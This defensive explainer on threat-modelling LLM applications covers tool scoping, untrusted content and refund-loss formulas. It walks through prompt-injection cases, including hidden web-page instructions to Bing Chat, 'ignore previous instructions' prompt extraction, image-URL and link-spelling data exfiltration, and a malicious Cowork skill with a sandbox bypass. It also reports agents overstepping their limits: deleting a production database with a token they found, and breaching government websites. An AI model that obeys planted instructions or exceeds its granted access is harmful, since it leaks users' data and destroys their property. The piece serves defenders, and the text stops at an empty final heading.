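# Scoping an LLM application's threat model: tools, untrusted content and multiple tenants

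## LLM applications, threat models and the three questions

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. An LLM application is ordinary software that sends text to such a model and uses what comes back, either by showing it to someone or by acting on it. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and email summarisers. Anyone securing one has to work out what could go wrong, and much of that depends on three facts about the design: whether the model can set off actions, whether it reads text that outsiders can write, and whether one running copy serves several customers who must not see each other's data.

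### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that order 4417 arrived broken and asks whether it can be returned. The application's code first assembles a document for the model. At the top is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to be polite and keep to the shop's own products. The customer's message goes underneath. Many applications also use retrieval, in which the code searches a store of documents and pastes the best matches into the same text. Here it would find a paragraph of the returns policy. Engineers call this whole text the context, and it is the only information the model has besides what it learned in training.

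The model then writes its output one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk on a year of testing such systems at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the process. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until a stopping rule ends the run. A token stays in the text once drawn, so an unlucky early draw affects everything after it.

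In a plain chatbot, the application shows the model's output to the customer and the request is over. If the shop gives the model a tool, which is a function the application runs when the model outputs a request for it, the context also contains a description of the tool. The model can then output a short structured request to look up order 4417. The application's code, not the model, reads this request, queries the order database and adds the result to the context. This separation is important because a developer can add a check that does not depend on the model before the code runs the tool. Once the result is in the context, the model runs again on the longer text, and its next output may be the reply to the customer or another tool request, such as one for a return label.

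*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes what feels like a conversation with an LLM as a single growing document. The user adds text, the model adds the most fitting next piece, and tool results are added in the same way. Harang classifies applications by what determines how the document grows. In a plain chatbot, the code makes one pass per message. Retrieval takes two passes, a lookup and then the writing, and the developer fixes both in advance. In a tool loop, the model's output determines the tool, the parameters and the number of rounds, and an application that works this way is an agent.

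### Instructions and data in one sequence

By the time the shop's assistant answers, its context holds text from the developer, the customer, the policy store and the order database. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that developers use tags to divide this sequence into roles such as system, user and tool, each with a degree of authority. System text outranks user text, and tool output should inform the model without commanding it. The tags are also part of the input, and although training teaches the model to give them weight, nothing in its architecture forces it to obey them.

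Ye and colleagues found that how a message sounded affected the role models internally assigned to it more than its role tag did. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then labelled messages from real users as tool output. Across four models, the probes assigned a probability of 76–88% to user text and no more than 20% to tool text.

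The measurement also correlates with behaviour. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to make an agent send away a private file by planting a command in a web page it had to summarise. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least like user text to 70% where it registered most like user text. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Larger models, which the researchers leave to later work, may well keep the roles further apart, but they would have to learn to do so, and learned behaviour has exceptions.

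In Harang's example of the difficulty, a user asks a model to translate a sentence into German, but the sentence itself says to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. The model may translate the sentence, answer twelve, or do both, and all three are reasonable continuations of the text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database executes them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's value separate so that the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. An LLM has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token,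 and he thinks it quite possible that no equivalent fix will ever exist. He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own, and limiting the damage that can result. This is his judgement about current LLMs and has not been proved, but the probe results are what one would expect if he is right.

### Threat models and prompt injection

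A threat model describes what needs protection, who might attack it, where they can reach the system, and the worst that could follow. The shop needs to protect, among other things, customers' addresses, the money it pays out in refunds, and its reputation. Harang counts anyone who can get their content into a prompt as a potential attacker. That includes every customer with access to the message box and, if the retrieval store contains product reviews, every reviewer. The worst outcome might be a refund to a fraudster, or one customer's address shown to another. Security engineers usually draw the system as a diagram and mark its trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. They then ask what a hostile sender could achieve at each boundary.

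The single sequence makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in a model's input to make it depart from what the developer or user wants. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man makes the usual distinction between direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat, and indirect injection, where they sit inside something the application asks the model to read, such as a web page, a document, an email or a support ticket. In David C's example of indirect injection, a recruiter uses a program that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model does so, even though the candidate has never had access to the recruiter's system.

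The term "jailbreaking" has been used in slightly different ways. *LLM01*, an entry in the first list of LLM risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, treated it as the same thing as direct injection. Harang uses it for making a model disobey its system prompt, and says that it is no security issue "unless you really squint hard". Both positions make sense, because OWASP's entry covers an attacker who uses the model to reach functions and data stores behind it, while Harang is talking about the model alone.

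Prompt injection still ranks first in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not make the top ten if risks were ranked only by number of incidents. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it. The ranking is best read as practitioners' opinion of where the danger lies.

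### The base case

The simplest application has no tools, reads only the developer's instructions and the current user's conversation, and serves one tenant. A tenant is a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system. A shop that runs its own assistant is a single tenant, however many shoppers use it. A software firm that runs one deployment of the assistant for two hundred customer shops has two hundred tenants.

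Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security consultancy NCC Group, comes close to calling this design ideal. The model takes in data from a user, returns a response, and shares no context with other users' sessions. He adds that the pattern is of limited use and unlikely to last. The chat window should also show the output as plain text, a condition that is easy to overlook. Harang's team found that a link in a model's answer could carry data from the session to an outside server when someone clicked on it, so a window that renders live links no longer fits the base case.

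The best-known example of what remains comes from the parcel firm DPD in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London with a missing parcel, could not get the firm's support chatbot to connect him to a person. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that he asked it for a joke instead, then for a poem, and it wrote verses about a useless chatbot that could not track parcels. It also swore, after acknowledging that it had a rule against swearing. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* adds that he told it to recommend better delivery firms and to exaggerate its hatred, and it called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". One post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chat.

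In threat-model terms, this is the mildest kind of direct injection. The attacker was the user, who typed every instruction himself, and the offensive text went only to him, at his request. The harm was to DPD's reputation. The BBC also mentions a car dealership's chatbot that had agreed a month earlier to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar, and in both cases the bot only produced text.

False text does more harm than rude text because people rely on it, and it can occur without an attacker. If the shop's assistant invents a ninety-day returns period, some customers will believe it. OWASP lists misinformation as a separate risk and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, counts it among the leading ones by number of incidents. In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a threat model written for the AI Village security community in 2023, the security consultant GTKlondike declined to call it a vulnerability.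 GTKlondike's view is that models work by predicting likely text, so security staff should treat false output as a known limitation and plan around it. For a developer, the classification mostly affects which team handles the problem.

A user may also extract the system prompt. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes how Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, did this by telling Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and asking what was at the beginning of the document above. Hiding the model's output does not reliably prevent this. Brauchler imagines a service that takes a joke and returns only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a joke with an instruction to answer "funny" if the first word of the system prompt begins with a letter from A to M. Each reply halves the possibilities, so a script can recover the prompt letter by letter, repeating some queries to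 filter out the model's mistakes. Developers lose little from a leak if they follow OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which advises them to keep passwords and other credentials out of the system prompt and not to treat it as a secret or a security control.

The last two problems in the base case are excessive use and logging. Every request uses computing time, so someone who sends a great many can run up the bill or crowd out other users. OWASP calls this unbounded consumption and recommends quotas for each source of requests. Harang points out that logs often store prompts and responses in full, so anyone who can read the logs can see whatever users confide to the chatbot.

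### The three questions

Everything in the base case is bad text, exposed instructions, a careless log or a large bill. A designer can find out how far an application departs from it by asking:

- Can the model call tools? A "yes" changes what the system can do, since a bad output can now become a bad action.
- Does the model read untrusted content, that is, text or images that someone other than the developer or the current user could have written? A "yes" changes who can steer the system, since people with no account on it can now put instructions in front of the model.
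- Does one deployment serve several tenants? A "yes" changes whose data is at stake, since a failure in one customer's session can now expose another customer.

The answers to the three questions are independent, so there are eight possible combinations. The questions partly overlap with the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's name for the combination of sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside.

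GTKlondike's 2023 diagram, an early example from the security field, draws trust boundaries between the model and outside sources of text, server functions, and private data. The boundary with outside sources applies in both directions. Users and websites can shape what the model writes, so its output deserves no more trust than their input. At the boundary with server functions, code should filter the model's requests before anything executes them. At the boundary with private data, the data store should check the model's access as it would an ordinary user's, because the model has no built-in access controls. GTKlondike assumed there were no filters between the model and either server functions or private data, and remarked that recent applications commonly had none.

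In February 2024, Brauchler went further and told architects to treat the model itself as a potential attacker and deny it anything they would deny an attacker. His leading example is a model that compares financial records and can therefore read several users' data at once. The ordinary interface would block a user's request for someone else's records, but the model has access to them, and the user can try to prompt it into revealing them. He also describes attackers who plant text in a forum thread so that the model misbehaves for the next person who asks for a summary.

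So published work had covered tools, outside text and other people's data by early 2024. The three questions make slightly finer distinctions than GTKlondike's boundaries. GTKlondike's diagram groups users, websites and emails as outside sources. This is reasonable, but a shop can close an abusive customer's account and has no similar control over whoever wrote a web page. The diagram also treats all private data as one category, whether it is the shop's own staff handbook or the order records of a rival shop on the same server.

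## Why tools turn a bad string into a bad action

When a plain chatbot goes wrong, it produces bad text, which does little harm until someone acts on it. If the shop gives its support assistant a tool for paying refunds, the same error can pay out money. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *Principles for coding securely with LLMs* that a model cannot do anything by itself. The application's code carries out each request using the application's own credentials, such as a database password or a key for the payment provider. The provider checks the key and pays without seeing the conversation that led to the request.

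### The most harmful call in reach

To find the worst case, a designer has to look at what the code would execute, whatever the assistant is for. Let T be the set of tools. For each tool t, let A(t) be all the argument values the code accepts. The reachable actions, R, are the pairs (t, a), with t in T and a in A(t), that the application's credentials permit. If H(t, a) is the harm that results from calling t with a, the harm of the worst single call is

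W = max H(t, a), taken over all (t, a) in R.

This expression does not include the system prompt. An instruction such as "refund only damaged goods" makes some calls less likely, but the model may not follow it, so every call stays in R unless code or credentials prevent it. In the base case, R is empty and all the harm comes from text.

An agent can make many tool calls, so a threat model has to consider the worst sequence of calls as well as the worst single call. A sequence can do more harm than any of its parts. Looking up a customer's address is harmless, and so is emailing a stranger, but an agent that does both can leak the address. An application with ten tools has ninety ordered pairs of different tools to consider, and longer sequences add more.

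The maximum is a pessimistic measure, but it is appropriate for an attacker who looks for the most harmful call and can try many wordings. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison argues that 99% "is a failing grade" in application security because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. W is still only an upper bound on harm. A well-trained model may refuse the worst call nearly every time, and a company deciding how much to spend on protection would want to know how often it refuses.

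### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program that misuses its own permissions on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the engineers gave it permission to write in the directory that held its statistics file. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

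Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers added the permission. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to write to it. The user supplies a capability for the output file, so the compiler never needs a file name.

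Like the compiler, the shop's assistant has authority from both the customer, who may see their own orders, and the shop, whose key can refund any order. This is the weakness David C meant when he called LLMs confusable deputies. Tymshare's first repair would help little here, because the model would have to choose the right authority for each request, and a persuasive message can change its choice. Capabilities still work, because the application's code can issue them before the model runs.

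### A refund tool in numbers

Suppose the shop's payment account holds £50,000 and the first version of the tool is pay(recipient, amount), with no restrictions on either argument. The worst possible call sends £50,000 to an attacker's bank account.

The shop then changes the tool to refund(order, amount), and the code looks up the card that paid for the order, so the model can no longer choose the recipient. A stranger now has much less to gain from steering the model. The largest possible loss is still £50,000, because a customer can place one real order and have the whole balance refunded to their card, but the shop would know who has the money.

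A cap of £100 per call limits the loss from any single call, but an agent works in a loop and can empty the account with 500 calls. At one call every seven seconds, that takes just under an hour.

A limit of ten calls an hour finally slows the loss, to £1,000 an hour. With a balance B, a cap c, a limit of r calls an hour and h hours before someone notices, the largest loss is

L = min(B, c × r × h).

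An unattended night of twelve hours costs at most £12,000. An unattended long weekend of fifty hours or more can still cost everything.

The limit has to count calls across the whole payment account, because with a limit per conversation an attacker who opens thirty conversations can take £30,000 an hour. If the counter resets on the hour, an attacker can also make ten calls at 1:59 and ten more at 2:00, taking £2,000 within a couple of minutes. The protection also slows some refunds, since anyone returning a £400 television now has to wait for a member of staff.

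### Sorting tools by their effects

How much harm a call can do depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides about coding agents, ties the amount of scrutiny to this, with free use for reversible work and a standing rule for anything that leaves the machine. The same approach gives the shop something like this:

| Effect of the tool | Example | Can the shop undo it? | Reasonable default |
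|---|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | Look up an order | Nothing to undo until the data leaves | Allow, for the current customer's data only |
| Writes reversibly | Add a note to an order | Yes, from the earlier version | Allow and log |
| Writes irreversibly | Delete a customer's account | No | Ask a person, or add a delay |
| Communicates outward | Email a courier | No | Fix the recipients, or ask a person |
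| Runs code | Analyse sales with a script | Depends on the script | Run it in a sandbox with no network |

Backups do not help with outward communication. As the slides put it, "disclosure has no undo".

A tool that runs code can do what all the other tools do, because a script can read, delete and send whatever its environment allows. *Agentic AI and Security* warns that once an application may run arbitrary commands, it is very hard to block a particular one. Its example is a coding assistant that should not read files outside a project but might be tricked into writing a script that does. Goedecke's test is that a developer should give a model such a tool only if they would offer the same function directly to users or are confident in the sandbox around it.

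### Scoping a tool before the model sees it

Goedecke's general rule is to assume that everyone who can contribute to the prompt has full control over the tool. A function for looking up past messages should therefore be fetch_messages() and not fetch_messages(user_id). If the function takes a user_id, the model can supply any customer's ID, by mistake or because someone tricked it. For a shop with 40,000 customers, R then contains 40,000 message histories. Without that argument, the code takes the customer's identity from the login session, which no text in the conversation can alter, and R contains one history. At worst, Goedecke writes, users then leak or delete their own data.

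This is close to Hardy's capability, since the tool given to the model already identifies the data and carries the permission to read it. The credentials the tool uses need the same care. If fetch_messages() connects to the database with a password that can read every customer's messages, one bug in the function makes the other 39,999 histories accessible again. If several tenants share that password, the bug also makes the histories of other companies' customers accessible.

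Limiting a tool to the current user's account reduces risk less when the tool affects other people. Goedecke's examples are send_message and make_transaction, which remain risky even with that limit. For these he wants either the user's manual approval or a guarantee that nobody else can contribute text to the prompt.

### Checks, approvals, sandboxes and outbound limits

An argument check is code that inspects a proposed call before the call runs. For a refund, the code can confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the amount does not exceed the price paid, less any earlier refunds. On a £40 order, this lowers the worst case from £100 a call to £40 in total. The code cannot confirm that the parcel arrived broken. Free text is harder to check than numbers. For example, code can verify an email's recipient but cannot reliably tell whether the body contains something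 private.

A check also covers only the tool it belongs to. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity, a Google coding tool that by default blocked access to files on a project's ignore list. When the file-reading tools blocked the model, it used the shell tool to print the file. The maximum therefore has to cover all the tools together.

An approval step holds a tool call until a person agrees to it. Goedecke advises developers to build this step into the tool's code rather than the prompt. If the system prompt just tells the model to ask first, an attacker who can steer the model can also make it skip asking. Approval suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones, since people stop reading approval requests they see all day. In one test that Willison reports, only 13.6% of paid developers refused a planted dangerous command.

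A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files a program can open and which servers it can contact. UT Austin's slides compare it with other protections against an attack in which a stranger submits code containing a comment that tells the reviewing agent to upload the user's private login key. Restoring the files from a checkpoint doesn't help, because the key has already been sent. A permission prompt displays the upload command, which helps if the user reads it. A file sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, and a network sandbox stops the upload, so either one is enough to stop this attack. The file sandbox doesn't protect a password that the developer leaves inside it with the agent.

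Outbound limits restrict where an application can send requests. Willison thinks this is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove without making the application much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits the requests that could carry data out. Malicious instructions can still enter the context and spoil an answer. OpenAI's head of security said the mode was "not meant for everyone", because users lose some functions.

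Rules for outbound traffic often permit more than their authors noticed. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved domains, one of which was Anthropic's own. The security firm PromptArmor planted instructions that made the agent upload the user's files to that domain with the attacker's account key. Because the domain was approved, the upload went through, and the files landed in the attacker's account.

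A second case from Willison concerns Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page the tool had already opened linked to it. This kept an attacker from having the model write private data into a new address. Ayush Paul instead built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to find the user's profile by spelling out their name. The sequence of page requests gave Paul the name, and the same attack recovered the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

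### Displayed text as an outbound channel

The base case required the chat window to show plain text. Many chat windows render images, which the browser requests from the address in the model's output. *Agentic AI and Security* describes an address that contains something like `foo.png?var=` followed by the stolen data. The image doesn't have to exist, because the attacker only needs the server's log of requests. The user also doesn't have to click anything, unlike with the links that Harang's team found. An application that renders images therefore has a tool that no developer listed, which can send a short text to any server.

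Developers can limit which servers a page can load images from. Salesforce did this for its Agentforce assistant, but one domain on its list of allowed servers had expired. Willison recounts that researchers registered the domain and received details of sales leads in their server logs. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a similar leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot Search, whose list included Bing. A Bing image-search URL can contain a second URL, which Bing then contacts, so Bing passed the title of a private email to the attacker's server.

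One example is Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's email, calendar, Teams chats and files. Microsoft's *Application card* calls approval the agent's "primary safety mechanism" and states that no irreversible action happens without explicit human consent. *Use Cowork* gives sending an email and posting in Teams as examples of actions that need permission.

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described an exception in which Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without approval, and users had no setting to change this. In the firm's demonstration, the user uploads a skill, which is a file of instructions for a type of task, and five of its 81 lines are malicious. The user then asks for a summary of the week's work, which triggers the skill. The malicious lines describe a service that makes document previews. Cowork follows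 them by fetching download links that work without a login, placing these links inside image addresses, and posting the images to the user in Teams. When the user opens the message, Teams requests the images from the attacker's server, which receives the links.

The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork normally switched between, and this model collected more documents. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and its report describes a demonstration rather than an actual theft. Five trials are weak evidence of how often attackers would succeed against real users, but one success shows that the attack was possible.

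A message to oneself sent data out only because Teams loads images, and it exposed whole files only because a short link can point to a file of any size. Without those two facts, the exemption looks reasonable, because such a message seems to reach no one else. A designer who sorts tools by effect therefore has to follow the output to wherever a program displays it. Administrators could block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, but users could then no longer print those files or open them in Word.

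Cowork's sandbox also had a gap. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains that the sandbox blocked network access, but a file-syncing service outside it accepted any web address. A malicious script in the sandbox could use this service to fetch a file of commands from the attacker's server. The script could then run the commands and send the results back through the service as part of another address. It could keep running after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on August 19 that it had dealt with it.

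### When text alone does the damage

The contrast between strings and actions is arguably too sharp, since a patient who follows invented medical advice may be harmed more than a shop that pays a wrong refund. Microsoft's card addresses a similar concern when it warns against using Cowork for medical decisions or legal filings without human review.

The objection is clearly right when a program acts on the text. Suppose the shop's assistant only labels complaints "valid" or "invalid", and a separate job refunds the valid ones each night. The model has no tools, but its labels determine which refunds are paid. Goedecke recommends treating model output like user input wherever code executes or displays it. Whoever scopes the threat model should therefore check whether anything acts on the output without a person deciding. The nightly job does, so its refunds belong in R.

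When a person decides whether to act on the model's output, the harm can be just as large, but it needs that person's cooperation every time. A customer may find a ninety-day returns period odd and check the website. The refund code makes no such check, and without a rate limit it can run the same bad request 500 times in an hour. Tools remove the reader who might have noticed the error, unless the developer adds a human reviewer or an automated check, but this doesn't make every application with tools more dangerous than every chatbot.

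### Harmful actions without an attacker

A bad action can also happen without an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that runs software for rental businesses. According to the OECD incident monitor entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

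The hosting company Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the delete command. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the PocketOS founder's explanation that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete data. Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

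The two accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, reports deleted backups and significant data loss. Abdelwahab says the backups only appeared to be missing and Railway restored all the data. Railway has an interest in the milder version, but it also knows firsthand what was recovered because it did the restoration.

In terms of the formula, deleting the database was in R from the moment the agent could read a file containing the token. R has to include the credentials an agent can find, as well as those the developer meant it to use. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway's fix, which did not involve the model, extended the 48 hours to both, moving deletion from the irreversible class to the reversible one.

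Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes another case, in which the agent deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, but it makes it hard to dismiss PocketOS as a freak accident.

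Sometimes an agent goes beyond the access its credentials allow. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that in June its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents got past security protections and into a Medicare data portal, but not into individuals' medical records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covers further cases involving financial, medical and government data.

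These incidents show that the formula's definition of R, which covered only what the credentials permit, is too narrow. If an agent can run code, contact the internet and find security flaws, R also includes whatever it can break into. Narrow credentials cannot limit what it can break into, so the sandbox has to restrict network access too.

Limits on tools are therefore worth having even if nobody hostile can reach the model. A model that errs by itself may make any call in R, and most of these will do far less harm than deleting a production database. But an attacker looks for the most harmful call, so the chance of reaching that maximum depends heavily on who can put text into the context.

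## Why untrusted documents add a new attacker

A customer who attacks the shop's assistant through the chat uses an account that the shop can close. Once the assistant also reads product reviews, incoming email or a courier's website, anyone who writes those texts can give the model instructions without visiting the shop. The most harmful tool call the assistant can make hasn't changed, but many more people can now try to trigger it, and the shop doesn't know most of them.

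Untrusted documents can also make the user the victim. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider an assistant that manages its user's email and calendar. The user gains nothing by attacking it, because it can do only what the user can already do. A stranger who emails the user could gain a lot, because the assistant would carry out the stranger's instructions with the user's permissions. The stranger doesn't have to be present for the attack, which can happen days after they send the email, when the user asks for a summary.

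### The first demonstrations

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, by hiding instructions in a page's HTML comments, where a visitor would not see them.

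In one test of Bing Chat, researchers used hidden text to instruct the model to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. One of them, playing a journalist, asked only about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot came up with its own questions, asking about the user's plans, then their work, then whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had the name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" community whose address contained the name in scrambled form.

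At that time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page because the filter covered only the chat box. In the mock assistant, an email told the model to forward that email to everyone in the address book, so the instruction could spread from one assistant to the next. Another injection had the model save part of the attack to its memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation, which made it load the instruction again.

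These demonstrations used models that have long since been replaced, and Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often each attack worked. Their injections into a code-completion tool became much less effective inside larger programs. The paper matters mainly because it identified this route of attack, which still exists wherever a model receives instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens.

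### Who could have written this?

A developer can test each source of text by asking who could have written any part of it. For the shop, the answers look like this:

| Source | Who could have written it? | Untrusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, anyone who can post a comment there, anyone who has broken in | Yes |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Yes |
| Uploaded file | Whoever made the file, often not the person who uploaded it | Yes, unless the user wrote it |
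| Support ticket | The customer, and anyone whose text the customer pasted in | Yes, when staff or another customer's session reads it |
| Tool result | Whoever filled in the fields that the tool returns | Depends on the field |
| Stored memory | Everyone whose text was in the context when the agent saved the note | As untrusted as the worst of them |
| Returns policy | Staff with permission to edit it | Usually not |

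Tool results are the easiest to misjudge. The shop owns the order database, but buyers fill in the delivery-instructions field, and one could type an instruction to the model there instead of "leave it with the neighbour". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give similar examples for a booking assistant. A hotel's description could contain an instruction to choose the expensive suite, and a calendar event created by someone else could contain instructions in tiny white type.

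The user can also deliver the attack by accident. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a website added a prompt to any text that visitors copied from it, so anyone who pasted the text into ChatGPT also pasted the prompt. The shop's login system would correctly record that the customer sent such a message, but the customer didn't write all of it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues rate the risk as low for a furniture shop's chatbot that searches only internal documents, provided that these don't include product reviews. A dishonest employee could still plant an instruction, but the company could presumably find out who did it. So a useful second question is whether the shop could identify a document's author and hold them to account. If the collection is too large to check by hand, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest also screening it with an injection detector.

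### Permissions that fall during a session

Once hostile text is in the context, it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives a compact notation for this. At step t the agent's context is C(t) = (T, U, I(t)), where T is trusted text such as the system prompt, U is untrusted text, and I(t) is the history of the agent's own reasoning and actions. An undefended agent chooses its next action from all three:

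A(t) = π(T, U, I(t)),

where π stands for the model's way of choosing. U appears in the formula for every action, including those that seem to have nothing to do with the document. The history matters as well. If the application deletes a web page from the context after the model has read it, the notes that the model made while reading are still there, and the page may have shaped them.

The developer therefore has to treat every later output as something an outsider may have steered. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a consequential action. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports similar advice from the UK's cyber security agency, which says a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it.

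One can write this as a rule. Let S(t) be everyone with text in the context at step t, and let P(s) be the set of tool calls the shop would let person s make directly. The calls permitted at step t are then

P(t) = the intersection of P(s) over all s in S(t).

During a session, people can join S(t) but never leave it, so P(t) can only stay the same or shrink. P(t) recovers when the application restarts with an empty context.

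Suppose a logged-in customer may look up their own orders and receive a refund of up to £40. Both calls are in P(t) at the start. The assistant then opens a courier's tracking page. The shop doesn't know who wrote the page and would let that person do little more than read the shop's opening hours. The application's code therefore records that outside text has entered the context and rejects refunds and order lookups from then on. This requires a flag in the code and a check inside each tool, neither of which the model controls.

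Blocking further lookups isn't enough if the model looked up the order before it opened the page, because the customer's address is already in the context. The code also has to block every way the address could get out, including images in the chat window. It is often simpler to have ordinary code fetch the tracking page and give the model one word, such as "delivered" or "lost".

Applied strictly, the rule would stop a support assistant from doing anything after it reads a customer's attachment, which is a lot to give up if attacks are rare and models mostly ignore them. Developers can also filter inputs, train models to prioritize real instructions, and mark which text is data. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these defenses as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The defenses have still improved, and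 in August 2026 Anthropic published strong results for the automatic checks in its coding agent.

Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he doubted such checks could stop. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper is malicious. Many honest packages have a similar setup step, so a filter or a well-trained model would find nothing odd in the text. He still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That seems right for an action as serious as an uncapped refund, but a good filter may well be enough for adding a note to an order.

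### What hostile text can do without tools

Even if the shop removes every tool and has the model only summarise product reviews for shoppers, a review of one toaster can contain an instruction to recommend that toaster over all the others. If the model follows the instruction, no data leaks and no money moves, but the shopper gets advice written by someone who stands to gain from the sale.

Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results and slant its answers towards a political persona. They also describe attacks that hide a source from the user. These may be the hardest to notice, because the answer still looks ordinary. An injected answer can also contain a link. In one test, the chatbot told the user that they had won a gift card and should hurry to verify their account.

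With retrieval, a planted document can keep affecting answers, because an attacker can write it to match many questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example from hiring. If code ranks CVs by similarity to the job advertisement and returns the best few, a hidden instruction in a CV does nothing because no model reads it. If a model then summarises those CVs, it reads any hidden instructions in them. An applicant can get into the top few by tailoring the CV to the public advertisement.

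In the shop's case, someone could post a review that contains an instruction to the model, along with the words customers use when they ask about returns. Suppose 300 customers a day ask about returns and the search picks the review each time. Even if the model followed the instruction only 1% of the time, it would give about three bad answers a day, with a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, treating each reading as independent). This continues until somebody finds and deletes the review, whereas an attacker who types into the chat box has to start again for every conversation.

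### The lethal trifecta

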